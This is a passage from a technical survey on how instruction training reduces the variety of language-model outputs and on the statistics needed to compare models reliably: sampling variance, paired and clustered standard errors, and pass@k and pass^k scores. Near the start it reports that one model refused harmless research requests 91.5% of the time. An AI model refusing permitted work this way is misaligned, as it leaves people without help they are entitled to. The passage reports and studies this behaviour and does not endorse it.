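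If all five of a model's answers to each prompt got the same label, its total would be a multiple of five. The totals for MiniMax, Qwen3 Next and DeepSeek R1 are not, so each model had mixed labels on at least one prompt, but the number of such prompts can't be worked out from the totals. The program sometimes missed hedged refusals, so some of the mixed labels could come from a change in phrasing rather than a change in decision.

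Kimi also refused 91.5% of the time when Weidener and colleagues asked for help with harmless research, so its perfect record is not evidence of good judgement.

Newer models also give varying results on practical tasks. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle-physics software, ran ten locally served models five times on each of 28 tasks. In 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, or 17.5%, the result changed between pass and fail. Each model's overall score varied little between runs, with an average standard deviation of 1.3 points out of 100.

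## How instruction training affects variation

Pinhanez and colleagues found that small chat models repeated their answers on multiple-choice tests far more often than the base models they came from. Researchers disagree about whether instruction training creates this consistency or brings out preferences the base model already had.

### From base model to chat model

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in two or three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses to instructions. This raises the probability of each example, so the model moves towards the mixture of responses in the data. SFT can in principle preserve the variety in its examples, but if they come from one or two other models with similar habits, the new model learns those habits.

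The second stage uses pairs of responses, one preferred over the other. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Its ideal result is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is the reward implied by the preferences, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose the old model compares time to a river in 60% of samples and to a thief in 40%, and the river's reward is higher by 0.2. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the river's odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4. Its share grows to 92%, so even a mild preference can almost eliminate the alternative.

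The third stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates its own responses, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is correct or whether code runs. Any correct method earns the reward, but the model's usual method comes up most often, so training reinforces it most often.

### Qwen3-14B before and after

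*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, March 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Both models were stored at 4-bit precision and answered each question ten times at temperature 1.0. The ten responses to a question formed an average of 9.26 clusters for the base model and 3.58 for the instruct model. All ten fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the instruct model.

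Liu clustered responses by how much their text overlapped, but it isn't clear how the overlap was measured. Liu describes comparing pairs of adjacent characters and joining responses with a Jaccard index of at least 0.4. But in a separate test of Mistral 7B Instruct, responses to the same question had an average index of 0.608 on this measure. Nearly all of them would merge at a threshold of 0.4, yet the main results show a single cluster for only 1% of this model's questions. Comparing pairs of words instead of characters would fit the results better. Liu also reports more questions with a single cluster at higher thresholds, which is impossible if the threshold is a minimum overlap.

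Some of the clusters do match differences in meaning. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model answered all ten times that they pass through the body harmlessly. But when asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it sometimes gave the popular misquotation and sometimes the historical version.

Other tests suggest that wording strongly affects the number of clusters. When Liu raised the response limit from 40 to 200 tokens for 50 of the questions, the instruct model's average rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30, and the share of single-cluster questions fell from 32% to 8%. Longer answers are unlikely to contain nearly three times as many different opinions, so most of the increase probably comes from added details and phrasing.

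Measures closer to meaning give conflicting results, so they don't settle the matter. When Liu grouped the instruct model's responses with the strict test of mutual implication used for semantic entropy, only 6 to 9% of questions had a single cluster. With embeddings, 78% and 92% had a single cluster, the figures mentioned earlier, which came from 50 questions answered by Mistral 7B Instruct. The two embedding models' cluster counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.033, so they gave almost unrelated results on which questions produced varied answers. Liu considers this an independent confirmation of the overall result, but it also casts doubt on what the clusters measure.

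The difference between the two versions of Qwen3 is still too large to dismiss, because Liu used the same questions, clustering and precision for both. It shows that instruction training made the wording of short answers much more uniform, but it is uncertain how much more uniform their meaning became.

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) also found less variation after instruction training. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, they clustered the embeddings of responses to 120 open-ended prompts. The largest cluster typically held 38% of the responses from the base model Qwen2.5-3B and 97% of those from its instruct version. They report that both figures come from eight samples per prompt, but 97% isn't possible with eight, so the instruct figure probably comes from the 64 samples in the main experiment. The clusters also reflect form as well as content, and the base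 model ran without a chat template, so some of the difference may be in layout.

Some of a base model's variety also consists of mistakes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared base and post-trained versions of the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B on tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct responses, 57 to 64% of the loss of variety in mathematics remained. In HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so the variety lost there was mostly wrong code.

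### Estimating uncertainty from disagreement

Some methods for detecting wrong answers, including semantic entropy, treat disagreement among samples as a sign of uncertainty, so they miss errors that the model repeats every time. They would therefore miss errors on the 40% of TruthfulQA questions for which Liu's text-overlap clustering put all ten of the instruct model's responses in one cluster.

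When a model gives the same answer all ten times, an uncertainty score based on differences between the answers is the same for right and wrong answers. The chance that it scores a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one is therefore 50%, the same as guessing. Liu instead uses the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which needs only one response. The model can still be unsure about individual tokens when it repeats an answer, and on the same questions this measure gave the wrong answer the higher uncertainty score 60.3% of the time.

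However, repetition does not fully explain why disagreement works poorly. Even on questions with several clusters, disagreement ranked wrong answers above right ones only 57.2% of the time, compared with 58.7% for token entropy. Disagreement might not work better for the base model either. That model averages 9.26 clusters out of a maximum of ten, so disagreement may vary too little between questions to separate right answers from wrong ones.

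Results also depend on the model and task. Semantic entropy reached 63.9% for answers of up to 200 tokens from Mistral 7B Instruct. Token entropy reached 72.4% for Qwen3-14B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but treating longer responses as more likely to be wrong reached 84.9%.

Liu recommends first measuring the share of questions whose sampled answers all fall into one cluster, and distrusting sampling-based estimates if that share exceeds 5%. Whether a model passes would often depend on the clustering method. Mistral 7B Instruct would pass when answers are clustered by text overlap (1%) but fail when they are clustered by embeddings (78% or more).

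### Which stage has the largest effect

Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO rather than SFT, based on Zephyr, a chat model made from Mistral 7B. Of 200 questions, the number whose answers all fell into one cluster rose from none in the base model to three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4.0%) after DPO. But the average number of clusters fell by about the same amount in each stage, so the evidence for attributing the narrowing to DPO alone is weak.

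Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found instead that responses were already similar after supervised fine-tuning, and they describe the later increases in similarity as modest. They studied OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, two families whose developers published the model after each training stage. The models answered each of 100 open-ended prompts from the Infinity-Chat collection 50 times at temperature 1.0.

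The table shows their results alongside those of Liu and of Karouzos and colleagues, who used 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories. More uniform responses give lower numbers in the rows on clusters and remaining variety, and higher numbers in the rows on cosine.

| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | clusters out of ten (Liu) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | not used |
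| Tulu 3 8B | clusters out of ten (Liu) | 9.46 | 9.02 | not measured | 9.31 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | variety left (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | variety left (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | mean pairwise cosine (Fortier and colleagues) | not measured | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | mean pairwise cosine (Fortier and colleagues) | not measured | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
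| Tulu 3.1 8B | mean pairwise cosine (Fortier and colleagues) | not measured | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | mean pairwise cosine (Fortier and colleagues) | not measured | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The word "modest" describes OLMo 3 better than Tulu 3, where DPO raised the cosine similarity by about 0.09. The figures after SFT are also hard to interpret without a base model for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.70 between responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. If that level applied here, the smaller Tulu model's responses after SFT would be barely more alike than responses with different ideas, and DPO would account for most of the convergence.

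Karouzos and colleagues did measure the base model, and found that SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both versions of OLMo 3. This supports Fortier and colleagues for this model family, but DPO removed another 23 points from the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to their training data, since the Think version was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, while the Instruct version used more varied sources. This explanation is plausible but not fully tested, because training for the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and restored some of the lost variety.

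The results also show why text overlap can be a misleading measure of variation. Stories by the Think version scored 0.80 on a measure of varied phrasing, up from 0.23 for the base model, but their score for variety in meaning was 0.20, down from 0.54.

The training stage that reduces variation most can differ even between two sizes of the same model. Yang and colleagues measured the average number of plausible next tokens during story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT reduced that number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

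### Adding metaphors to the training data

To find out whether SFT can create a preference, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of these metaphors were about the five topics they later tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then sampled 100 metaphors per topic from the trained model.

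The model still most often used a river as a metaphor for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. Across the five topics, the most common image appeared in 39% of responses on average. These tendencies probably came from pretraining, since the instruction-training examples contained none of these images in metaphors.

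In the next experiment, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common, its share rose to between 48 and 92%, depending on the topic. When it had been the sixth most common, its share reached 1 to 12%. They also tried implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and doubt as a piece of sushi left out too long. The model adopted none of them, even after 14 passes through the training data, and usually kept using its previous most common metaphor. Training all the parameters, rather than a small set of added ones, gave similar results.

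Fortier and colleagues' follow-up experiment suggests that SFT can introduce a new preference, but needs more examples to do so than to strengthen an old one. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor, the model began to adopt it after five to seven copies, still less than 1% of the training examples. Their stated conclusion, that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, is therefore too strong. Commercial training sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat an idea often enough to introduce a preference.

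### Base models that repeat themselves

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no further training. Since base models only continue text, the researchers gave them the start of a metaphor to complete, such as "time is", in three contexts. The basic prompt introduced the phrase with "Here is a metaphor about time". The second listed three familiar metaphors first, and the third began with "Sure! Happy to help." as a chat assistant might.

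Responses to the basic prompt varied, with some comparing time to a rubber band or a worm. With the assistant opening, the base models became much more repetitive. Each figure below is the share of 100 responses that used the most common image.

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
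| OLMo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Time was the extreme case, and for most other topics no image reached half of the responses.

The listed examples mattered too. When the prompt listed three clichés, 99% of the metaphors for time were rivers or thieves. With three less conventional metaphors, the figure was 29%, and the rest used 26 different images. Clichés in a prompt may lead a base model to continue with more clichés. The assistant opening contains no metaphor, so it is better evidence that the base model associates this kind of helpful reply with familiar ideas. That association may come partly from chatbot conversations in the pretraining data, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

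An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the idea that a few words can make a base model behave more like a chat model. They had the Llama 3 70B base model write most of each response. Whenever it gave no next token a high probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these words came near the start of the response, and the base model had fewer plausible next tokens after them.

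### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers prompted the base models. Liu's base model gave varied text when answering factual questions. Fortier and colleagues' base models also gave varied text under a basic prompt, but their output varied less when the prompt resembled a chat. Both results are compatible with the explanation that a base model can continue text in many styles and instruction training makes the assistant's style the default.

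But training affects more than style. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose answers at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B. They ran each prompt 200 times and calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed shares. In the 70/30 example, the distance is 0 if the model matches the request exactly and 0.3 if it always chooses A.

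Averaged over five distributions, the distance rose from 0.19 in the Llama 3.1 8B base model to 0.34 in its instruct version, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo-2, it grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL. The base models also did poorly at this task, and the Llama, Mistral and Qwen base models all failed when asked to choose among five options with unequal probabilities.

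Jang and colleagues then kept the prompt fixed and changed only the parameters, adding a fraction α of the difference between the trained model and the base model:

θ = θ_base + α × (θ_trained − θ_base)

As α increased from 0 to 1, the distance rose from 0.236 to 0.317 for OLMo-2 after SFT and from 0.198 to 0.459 for Qwen2.5. It was higher still at α = 1.25, beyond the released models. The prompt was always the same, so different prompting can't explain the increase. Further training doesn't always have this effect, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more pretraining on code, did slightly better than the ordinary base model.

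Pretraining can also narrow the output. Wu and Farnia gave three base models the first few tokens of passages from the models' own training data. The models' continuations were less varied than the originals, even with sampling from the full next-token distribution. The effective number of continuations was 12% lower for OLMo and about 8% lower for Pythia and GPT-Neo. These continuations were only two to four tokens long, so they show little about whole responses.

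The most likely explanation is that pretraining provides many of the models' most common ideas, while instruction training makes them the default and often more dominant. Instruction training can also change which idea is most common. In Fortier and colleagues' experiments, the Llama base model's most common image for nostalgia was a time machine, but after supervised fine-tuning it was a photograph. Liu is therefore wrong to rule out pretraining as a cause. But convergence in a base model under one prompt doesn't show that later training has only a small effect.

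### Temperature, model size and reasoning training

Raising the temperature can only partly restore the lost variety. If a model chooses one of two options 95% of the time at temperature 1.0, it would still choose that option 88% of the time at 1.5, and no temperature would give an even split. In Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered the average share of the most common image from 39% to 28%, but the most common image for each of the five topics stayed the same.

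Higher temperatures can also make responses worse. Ahmed and Elafifi raised the temperature of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 1.0 to 1.5 on open-ended prompts, and its average score fell by 0.81 points on a 10-point scale. Choosing a typical response from the largest cluster did not make up for the loss.

Chat models are often less sensitive to sampling settings than base models, but the difference is sometimes small. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on science and mathematics questions while raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and top-p from 0.9 to 1.0. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the Llama 3 70B base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its instruct version. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where the base model lost 17 points and the instruct version lost 12.5.

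Model size seems to matter less than the training recipe for open-ended responses. In the table of training stages, the small and large models within each family have almost the same final cosine. The models in Liu's comparison across families differ in more than size. Qwen3-14B's responses formed a single cluster for 28.5% of questions, compared with 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1% for Mistral 7B, so the smallest model was not the most varied.

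Training a model to reason before answering also makes its final answers less varied, but the reasoning text may not be the cause. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think version of OLMo 3 skip its reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points, but on nearly all tasks its final answers became no more varied. The researchers did not measure variety in the reasoning, which could differ even when the answers agree.

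Versions of OLMo 3 that went directly from the base model to RL, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so RL does not always cause a large loss. But they solved only 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the Think version. Majority voting over 16 samples raised their accuracy by 22 to 26 points and the Think version's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, voting made every version less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question tested for.

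## How many samples a comparison needs

A benchmark score is an average over sampled responses, so a second run usually gives a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the value it estimates. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces the standard error, but how much depends on whether the claim is about only the benchmark's prompts or prompts in general.

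### The variance of a benchmark score

Suppose a model answers n prompts K times each and has a probability pᵢ of answering prompt i correctly. One response scores 1 or 0, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging K independent samples divides that variance by K. The benchmark score is the average over all n prompts, so its variance is the sum of the n separate variances divided by n². If W is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the average within-prompt variance, the result is

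variance for these prompts = W / (nK)

This covers only the luck involved in drawing responses. If the prompts are a random selection from a larger population, a different selection might have been easier or harder. The between-prompt variance B is the variance of pᵢ across that population, and averaging over n prompts divides it by n. The two parts add up:

variance for prompts in general = B / n + W / (nK)

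More prompts reduce both terms, while more samples per prompt reduce only the second. For graded scores, the variance of the scores on prompt i replaces pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The formula for benchmark accuracy is enough for choosing a model to process a fixed set of documents, but a claim that one model is better at mathematics requires the formula for generalized accuracy.

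The second formula also assumes that the prompts are drawn at random, which is rarely true of a benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### An example with 200 prompts

A model with a 0.9 probability of answering each of 100 prompts correctly, and a 0.3 probability for each of another 100, has an expected score of 60%. The within-prompt variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15. Each prompt's probability is 0.3 from the mean, so the between-prompt variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

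| Design | Responses | For these prompts | For prompts in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 sample each | 200 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 200 prompts, 10 samples each | 2,000 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 200 prompts, unlimited samples | unlimited | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times that of a single model. On these 200 prompts, it is 3.9 points with one sample per prompt and 1.2 with ten. A measured gap of 3 points is therefore not statistically significant with one sample, but with ten it is about 2.4 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. Because the measured gap varies between experiments, a true gap of 3 points would reach significance in about 69% of experiments with ten samples and 12% with one.

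When a comparison is meant to hold for prompts in general, sampling the same prompts repeatedly soon stops helping. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest factor by which repeated sampling can reduce the variance as 1 + W/B. In the example, this factor is 2.7, so the standard error can shrink by at most 39%. In the paper's coding benchmark, the median factor was 1.34, which allows the standard error to shrink by only 14%.

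A common mistake is to treat all nK responses as independent. With 200 prompts and ten samples each, this gives a standard error of 1.1 points, when the correct value is 0.9 for these prompts and 2.3 for prompts in general. Zhou and colleagues found both errors in real data from hosted models, most of them closed. Intervals computed this way were typically about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed set of problems and half as wide for new ones.

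Running only part of a fixed benchmark brings back some of the between-prompt variance. For a random subset of m out of n prompts, the first term becomes (1 − m/n) × B/m. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives this formula for experiments with judges, but it applies to any score. In the example, with a budget of 200 responses, one sample from every prompt gives a standard error of 2.7 points, and two samples from half the prompts give 3.5.

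### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Two models usually find many of the same prompts difficult. If both answer the same prompts, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and part of the effect cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison makes use of this by subtracting the scores prompt by prompt. The standard deviation of the n differences, divided by √n, is the standard error for prompts in general. In terms of the variances of models A and B,

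variance of the difference = [B_A + B_B − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B) + (W_A + W_B) / K] / n

The covariance term is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same prompts. An unpaired comparison leaves it out. For two models like the one above, the standard errors depend on the correlation between their success probabilities as follows.

| Samples per prompt | Unpaired | Paired, correlation 0.5 | Paired, correlation 1 |
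|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| unlimited | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 |

Pairing and repeated sampling work best together, because pairing reduces the effect of the choice of prompts and repeated sampling reduces the remaining noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve about half of the problems, an unpaired comparison with one sample each needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over many samples lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

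If the claim is only about the prompts in the benchmark, pairing does not change the standard error, because the choice of prompts adds no error.

Even a careful paired design can have too few questions. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared question-answering systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, generating every answer three times. Their system scored 0.060 higher than a simpler one on correctness, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.080 to +0.200. With the same spread, they would need more than five times as many questions for the interval around a difference of that size to exclude zero.

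Comparing more models makes false positives more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models and applies it to six open ones, which form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. The tests aren't independent because the pairs share models, so the exact figure differs, but some correction is necessary. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. In the example with ten samples on a fixed set, this raises the gap needed for significance from 2.4 to 3.6 points.

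### Prompts that come in groups

Benchmarks often contain several questions about one text, or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads the text may get all of its questions wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks:

clustered variance = (1/n²) × Σ over groups (Σ over prompts in the group (sᵢ − s̄))²

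Here sᵢ is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other, while unrelated ones tend to cancel out.

Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 texts, Miller obtained a standard error of 1.34 points for a closed Anthropic model, compared with 0.44 without clustering. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per text, the standard error was 0.51 with clustering and 0.46 without.

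Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems to test the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. With the repeated templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

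The design effect, 1 + (V − 1)ρ, is a standard approximation for this loss. It is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance, where V is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. The templates had a ρ of about 0.74, so ten variants per template multiply the variance by 7.7 and the standard error by 2.8. The measured standard error ratio was higher, about 3.5, mainly because the 100 templates with one variant each were a large share of the available templates, which made their score unusually stable.

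Clustered standard errors are unreliable with very few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the ten in each set, the clustered intervals contained the correct score 85% of the time instead of 95%. For the grouped designs, Qiu raised this to between 93% and 98% by estimating ρ from a separate pilot with other questions and using it to widen the ordinary intervals.

### Shared seeds and low temperatures

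Giving two models the same random seed does not remove the noise from a comparison. The seed fixes the random numbers, but each model turns them into tokens using its own probabilities. Once the two texts differ, the same random number no longer has a comparable effect. Rerunning a benchmark with the same seed doesn't help either, because it repeats the same draws. Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only for exactly the same model.

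Sampling two models with a shared source of randomness can still make some comparisons more precise. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show that this lowers the variance of the difference in scores if it makes the two models succeed or fail together. They prove that this happens for one-token answers when there are only two options or the models are similar enough. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, they reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples, which is equivalent to halving the standard error for the same number of samples.

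Sampling models with shared randomness assumes that they use the same token vocabulary. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to help most with closely related models, such as a model and its quantized version. The method is riskier when a judge compares two models' responses directly. If more than two models are ranked by win rate in this way, sharing the randomness can change the ranking, even with unlimited samples.

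Lowering the temperature is no better a way to reduce noise, and Miller advises against it. Suppose each of the 200 prompts in the example has two possible one-token answers. Greedy decoding would always be right on the prompts where the probability of a correct answer is 0.9 and always wrong on those where it is 0.3. The within-prompt variance would disappear, but the score would fall from 60% to 50% and the between-prompt variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.25. The standard error for prompts in general would stay at 3.5 points.

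When the answer to a multiple-choice question is the first token, an experimenter with downloaded weights can use the probability of the correct token as the score instead of sampling answers. This removes the within-prompt variance without changing the expected score, so one calculation is as precise as unlimited samples of the same question. The method doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to generate.

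### Mean, all-of-k and any-of-k scores

A precise average can still be the wrong statistic for measuring consistency, because a model that is right 60% of the time on every prompt has the same mean accuracy as one that is always right on 60% of the prompts and always wrong on the rest. The table compares these two models with the one from the example, using five samples per prompt. The last column assumes that each prompt has two possible answers.

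| Model | Mean | All five right | At least one right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every prompt | 60% | 7.8% | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | 60% | 29.6% | 91.6% | 57.7% |
| always right on 60% of prompts | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The mean score is the expected result for a user who asks once. The all-of-k score, usually written pass^k, suits work that has to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for customer service agents, which should handle the same request correctly for every customer. The any-of-k score, or pass@k, suits tasks where software can check the results and keep a correct one, such as code with tests.

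Ranking models by average accuracy can give the opposite order from ranking them by whether any of many attempts succeeds. In an example from Wang, model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B's average accuracy is five times as high, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, A would solve every problem and B only half.

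Comparing scores at different values of k also shows whether failures are spread evenly across tasks. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters completed 81.6% of retail service tasks on a single attempt and 56.1% on all four attempts. The four-attempt figure would be 44% if every task had an 81.6% chance of success, and 81.6% if the model always failed the same tasks. The model was therefore much less reliable on some tasks than on others, but many of its failures were occasional.

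To estimate these scores, an experimenter draws N samples, with N at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones for each prompt. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the unbiased estimates are

all-of-k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

any-of-k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

If six of ten answers are correct, the all-of-five estimate is 6/252, or 2.4%. The any-of-five estimate is 100%, because only four answers are wrong, so any five must include a correct one. The experimenter then averages each estimate over all prompts.

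The unbiased all-of-k estimate is zero for any prompt with fewer than k correct samples. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) therefore uses (c/N)ᵏ, which is biased upwards. For a prompt with a true success rate of 60%, this formula averages 13.3% with ten samples, although the true all-of-five score is 7.8%. The unbiased estimate is better for a benchmark score, because higher estimates on other prompts balance the zeros when many prompts are averaged.

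Any-of-k and all-of-k scores both need more samples than the mean success rate does. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* warns that any-of-k estimates are very noisy when k is close to N, the number of samples per prompt. When k equals N, each prompt counts as either solved or unsolved, and one lucky response can make it count as solved. All-of-k scores also magnify errors in the estimated success rate. Near a rate of 90%, a change of one percentage point shifts the all-of-five score by more than three points.

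### Rare behaviours

For a rare behaviour, such as occasional compliance with a dangerous request, the first problem is to see it at all. If it occurs in a share q of samples, the probability of seeing it at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 95% gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

| Frequency of the behaviour | Samples needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
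| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the frequency of a behavior that never appears in the samples. If it appears in none of ten samples, its true frequency could still be as high as 26% at the same level of confidence. When the number of samples, N, is larger, the upper limit is roughly 3/N.

Seeing a behaviour at least once takes far fewer samples than measuring how often it occurs. With 59 samples, an estimated frequency of 5% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to about 2 points either way would take roughly 460 samples.

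These numbers apply to repeated samples from one prompt, or to one sample from each of many randomly chosen prompts. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of all responses might appear occasionally on every prompt, or in every response to one prompt in twenty. Drawing 59 samples from a single prompt would probably reveal the first pattern, but has only a 5% chance of revealing the second. Drawing one sample from each of 59 prompts has a 95% chance of revealing the behaviour in either case.

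### From pilot to report

A comparison starts with a decision about its target (these prompts or prompts in general) and about the smallest gap worth detecting. The next step is a pilot with at least two samples per prompt, because a single sample can't separate the two variances. If p̂ᵢ is the share of correct samples on prompt i, the estimates are

Ŵ = average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × K / (K − 1)

B̂ = variance of the p̂ᵢ across prompts − Ŵ / K

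The subtraction matters because the p̂ᵢ would differ even if all prompts were equally difficult. Suppose a pilot with four samples per prompt gives a Ŵ of 0.15 and a variance of 0.1275 among the p̂ᵢ. Then B̂ is 0.1275 − 0.15/4 = 0.09. For a paired comparison, the experimenter calculates the variance of the differences between the models and subtracts (Ŵ_A + Ŵ_B) / K.

Some researchers instead run the whole benchmark K times and use the spread of the K scores as their measure of noise. This misses the between-prompt variance and estimates the within-prompt variance inefficiently. In a simulation Wang describes, with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

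Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs for the pilot, but this gives only a rough guide. When they estimated the factor 1 + W/B from two runs on half of their problems, the estimate differed from the value for the other half by about 0.26 on average, a large difference compared with a typical value of 1.34. Published results for individual prompts can also replace a pilot. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified to predict how the choice of repositories would affect the scores of other submissions. For a typical submission, the prediction was within 3% unless all the tasks came from a single repository.

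Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a gap δ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × [B_A + B_B − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B) + (W_A + W_B) / K] / δ²

For a gap of 3 points between two models like the one in the example, with a correlation of 0.5, this gives:

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,400 | about 3,400 |
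| 4 | about 1,440 | about 5,760 |
| 10 | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

With only 200 prompts, even unlimited samples per prompt would not be enough for a claim about prompts in general, because the smallest gap detectable with 80% probability would still be 5.9 points. For a claim about only these 200 prompts, 14 samples per prompt are enough, because the terms for B and the covariance drop out.

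If new prompts cost nothing, one sample from each of as many prompts as possible is the most efficient design for prompts in general, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives from a variance formula of the same form. But someone has to write and check each new prompt. If a prompt costs c_p and a response costs c_r, the best number of samples according to Zhou and colleagues is

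K = √(W × c_p / (B × c_r))

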